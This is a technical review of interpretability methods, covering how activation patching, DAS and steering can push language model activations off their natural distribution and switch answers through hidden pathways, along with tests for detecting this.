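### Mixtures of natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that such mixtures can leave the natural distribution. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural states for one answer fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, the states (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on the edge. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), whose distance from the centre is

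√(r² + r²) = √2 r

This is 41% further out than any natural state, yet each coordinate is within its own natural range.

The general version of the proof covers any number of coordinates. If the natural states form a convex set, all mixtures stay inside it only when the set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. The proof doesn't establish how often mixtures fall outside other convex sets. If states are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random mixtures leave it.

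Grant and colleagues then measured the divergence that three common methods cause in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two conditions.
- Sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces an activation with the autoencoder's imperfect copy.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions whose values switch the answer when copied between prompts, as Minder and colleagues did to choose between passage and memory.

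They used the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must travel to match another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. (Clamping a feature to many times its maximum probably goes further still.)

Such divergence can be harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a vector v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and adding v to the activation h changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Their example is a small network with four inputs and three units:

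unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is active and B otherwise. Each answer has two natural states. Mean-difference patching adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
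| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch switches both B states to A, a success rate of 100%. In one case it works through unit 1, which also produces natural A answers. In the other it works only through unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. Mean clamping would also fail here, because the average of the two natural A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), activates no unit, so the network would answer B.

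A hidden pathway can also have effects that an experiment misses. In a larger version of the network, activity in unit 3 makes a third answer, C, more likely when another input is high. A researcher who tested the patch only with low values of that input would not see this effect.

A divergence between the clamped and natural pathways matters for claims about how the model normally produces an answer, but it may not matter for claims about whether a direction can control that answer.

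### A direction that opens a dormant route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe one way a hidden pathway can produce exactly the expected result. Their toy network copies a number x into hidden units h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is connected to the output but always zero, which makes it dormant.

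The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. Copying its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ instead also gives 5. The patch along the combined direction works because h₁ differs between the runs, and the patch transfers that difference to h₂.

MLPs can have many such directions. The output matrix of an MLP in GPT-2 Small maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on sentences like the John and Mary example to find a direction that represents which name came first. They did this in the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the share of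 the logit gap between the names that each patch removed. A share above 100% means that the patch reversed the average preference.

| What the patch copied | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

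In the MLP, most of the direction's effect depended on a part that cannot affect the output by itself, and copying the whole activation had a small effect in the opposite direction. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything, so the researchers instead removed the part that three important later heads do not read, and the effect remained. Every earlier component has to write to the residual stream to affect later layers at that position, so a dormant route around the patch is less likely there. This is some reassurance about Minder and colleagues' direction, which is also in the residual stream.

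Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights map to zero, so a correct direction can have a disconnected part too. When they removed the disconnected part of h₃, the true route in the toy network, the patch kept only 20% of its effect. With x = 1 and a source value of 5, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

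That result depends on the length of the remaining vector. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues did not restore its length. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, as in an ordinary patch along a direction, the output is 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction. If neither vector is rescaled, the misleading one keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true one does. The toy network therefore cannot settle whether the test works, because it has a single output and only one direction in its hidden layer affects that output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of its directions are artificial, since rotating the coordinates would exchange them.

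Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction changed GPT-2's preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, while similar methods in their own work reached about 85%. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a component that removes nearly half of the gap matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Their comparison with the whole MLP activation is also hard to dismiss. But neither side knew in advance which pathway GPT-2 uses.

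### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoid this problem by planting hidden pathways in real models. They run 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the two tasks, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

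Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input to an MLP at the last position, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every benchmark prompt and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If an intervention pushes u·x above b, the unit becomes active and can change the answer.

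Liu and Chen count an intervention as successful if it produces the answer of the prompt it imitates. They then switch off the planted pathways. If the answer flips back, the success came through the wrong mechanism. This method labels every intervention exactly, which no experiment on an unaltered model can do.

They planted four kinds of pathway:

- Silent pathways add new units that write directly towards particular tokens.
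- Hijacking pathways drive one existing neuron beyond its usual range.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unnatural.

The in-range pathways resemble the point (r, r) in the disc example, where each coordinate is normal but the pair is not.

### Detecting the wrong mechanism

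One check is to measure how far the altered activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen tried two measures: the distance to the nearest natural activation, and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the altered activation's natural neighbours, which they call local PCA. They scored each measure by its AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine success.

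On the "he" or "she" task, both distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and kind of pathway. Scores below 0.5 mean that wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change alter the answer, while the natural mechanism often needs a larger one. The strength of the planted units may therefore affect these scores. On the "is" or "are" task, neither distance scored above 0.62.

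Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), looks at what happens after the intervention. It has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the last position, separately for each answer.
2. Run the intervention and measure the logit gap between the two answers.
3. Run it again, clamping each later neuron to its natural range for the answer that the intervention produced.
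4. Divide the lost part of the gap by the median gap on natural prompts.

The ranges exclude the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. If G is the gap in favour of the chosen answer, G′ the gap after clamping and M the median natural gap,

HPC = max(0, G − G′) / M

Suppose M is 4 and an intervention produces "she" with a gap of 5. If range clamping reduces the gap to 0.5, HPC is 4.5/4, or about 1.1, which means the answer depended heavily on neurons outside their natural ranges. If the gap stays at 5, HPC is zero.

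For silent, hijacking and distributed pathways, this test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the pathways push individual neurons outside their ranges, which is what the test detects. Liu and Chen point out that for silent pathways, the clamp practically repeats the operation that defines the label. The scores are also averages over separate configurations. Pooling all the interventions on GPT-2's "he" or "she" task lowers its scores to between 0.68 and 0.77.

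In-range pathways are the harder test. The last column of the table shows results with an extra step before the clamp. This step moves each later layer's activation onto a flat surface fitted to its 30 nearest natural neighbours with the same answer, and it can detect an unusual combination of neuron values even when every neuron is within its range.

| Model | Task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Range clamping | Projection, then range clamping |
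|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | he/she | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Small | is/are | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | he/she | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 1.4B | is/are | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 6.9B | he/she | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B | is/are | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | he/she | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | is/are | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Range clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. The projection helped in all three, but on Qwen's "he" or "she" task no method was reliably better than chance. The results for that task come from only 6 of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes to score.

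The exact figures can depend on the hardware. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and some AUROCs changed by up to 0.21. Averages over three random seeds varied much less.

### How optimisation finds hidden pathways

DAS searches for the direction that changes the answer most effectively, so it can find a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen trained it on models with silent, hijacking or distributed pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. On the "is" or "are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen.

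They also prevented DAS from using the 32 directions along which activations vary most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This should remove most of the genuine signal. On "he" or "she", the restricted search still succeeded on 8% to 26% of prompts, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate from a trained direction is therefore weak evidence about the natural mechanism unless other evidence rules out a shortcut.

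In GPT-2, adding a training penalty that grows as later MLP activations move away from natural ones largely solved the problem for unrestricted DAS. On the "he" or "she" task, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended mainly on the planted units from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, and lowered the success rate only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It did not solve the problem for the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes still depended on planted units.

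### Unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen ran the range test on unmodified models. They counted successes with an HPC above 1, which means the clamp removed more than a typical natural gap. They added the John and Mary task for most of the models.

At most 0.8% of successes from ordinary interventions, including full patches, mean differences and DAS, crossed this threshold in GPT-2 and Pythia, and none did in Qwen. Restricted DAS gave similar results in Pythia. When it excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found, it succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia 6.9B, and none of those successes crossed the threshold.

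Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the "is" or "are" task, 49 of 154 restricted successes crossed the threshold with one direction of variation excluded, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. On the "he" or "she" task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20 and involved naturally active neurons that had left their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism and later layers may compensate for the range clamp itself.

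The low rates elsewhere are evidence against only hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes of this kind, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through in-range combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last position, and in the two largest models only every second layer. It could have missed a natural pathway that used attention or an unusual combination of ordinary activations.

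### Staying close to natural states

Another approach is to choose interventions that stay near the natural distribution. Grant and colleagues add a term to DAS training that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, it also helped the learned directions work on new classes. The term penalises both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to remove hidden pathways.

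Manifold steering applies a similar idea to gradual changes. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop. They then replaced the model's activation with points along the curve between two averages, or with points on a straight line between the same two averages.

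If the seven days were spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre. The centre is equally far from every day, so a state near it corresponds to no particular day. The shorter path around the circle would pass through Tuesday and Wednesday instead.

Along the curve, the model's output probability moved steadily from one day to the next, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not adjacent. Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's natural output distributions and added up how far each steered path deviated from that curve.

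| Task | Along the fitted curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far on average. The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. For days of the week, the path they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for a straight line.

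This is good evidence that the shape of the natural activations matters for the output, but weaker evidence that steering along the curve uses the natural mechanism. The planted pathways showed that a model can produce a normal answer through an abnormal mechanism. The method also requires concepts whose values the researcher can list and arrange in order or on a grid, which is easier for weekdays than for a persona or a false belief.

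### A distribution check on stated confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) checked their interventions for divergence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a study of how a model states its confidence in words or numbers. They gave Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the model's own answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in that answer. The model might work out the rating only when it reaches the request, or it might assess the answer earlier and store the result.

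The researchers concluded that the model mostly assesses its confidence before it processes the request for a rating. The important positions were the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the rating. Steering was most effective in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. Copying the line-break activation from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse raised it. Mean clamping at either position partly disrupted the ratings. The assessment at the line break must form before the model processes the request, because a model cannot attend to later text.

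The stored assessment contains more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38.0%. Stated confidence therefore reflects more than the uncertainty that output entropy measures.

To check for divergence, Kumaran and colleagues compared the changes their interventions made to the residual stream with the natural differences between pairs of questions. The changes stayed within that natural variation for all four interventions (steering, restoring activations, mean clamping and swapping). They were about as large at the token right after the line break, where the same interventions had almost no effect on the rating. The size of the disturbance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the changes in the rating.

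The check doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, because it measures distance where the intervention takes place. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often scored as more natural on such distances than genuine successes did. The agreement between several kinds of intervention is stronger evidence, especially since one kind, the swaps, inserts whole activations from real runs. Clamping later neurons to the ranges they have when the model naturally gives the same rating would test the mechanism more directly.
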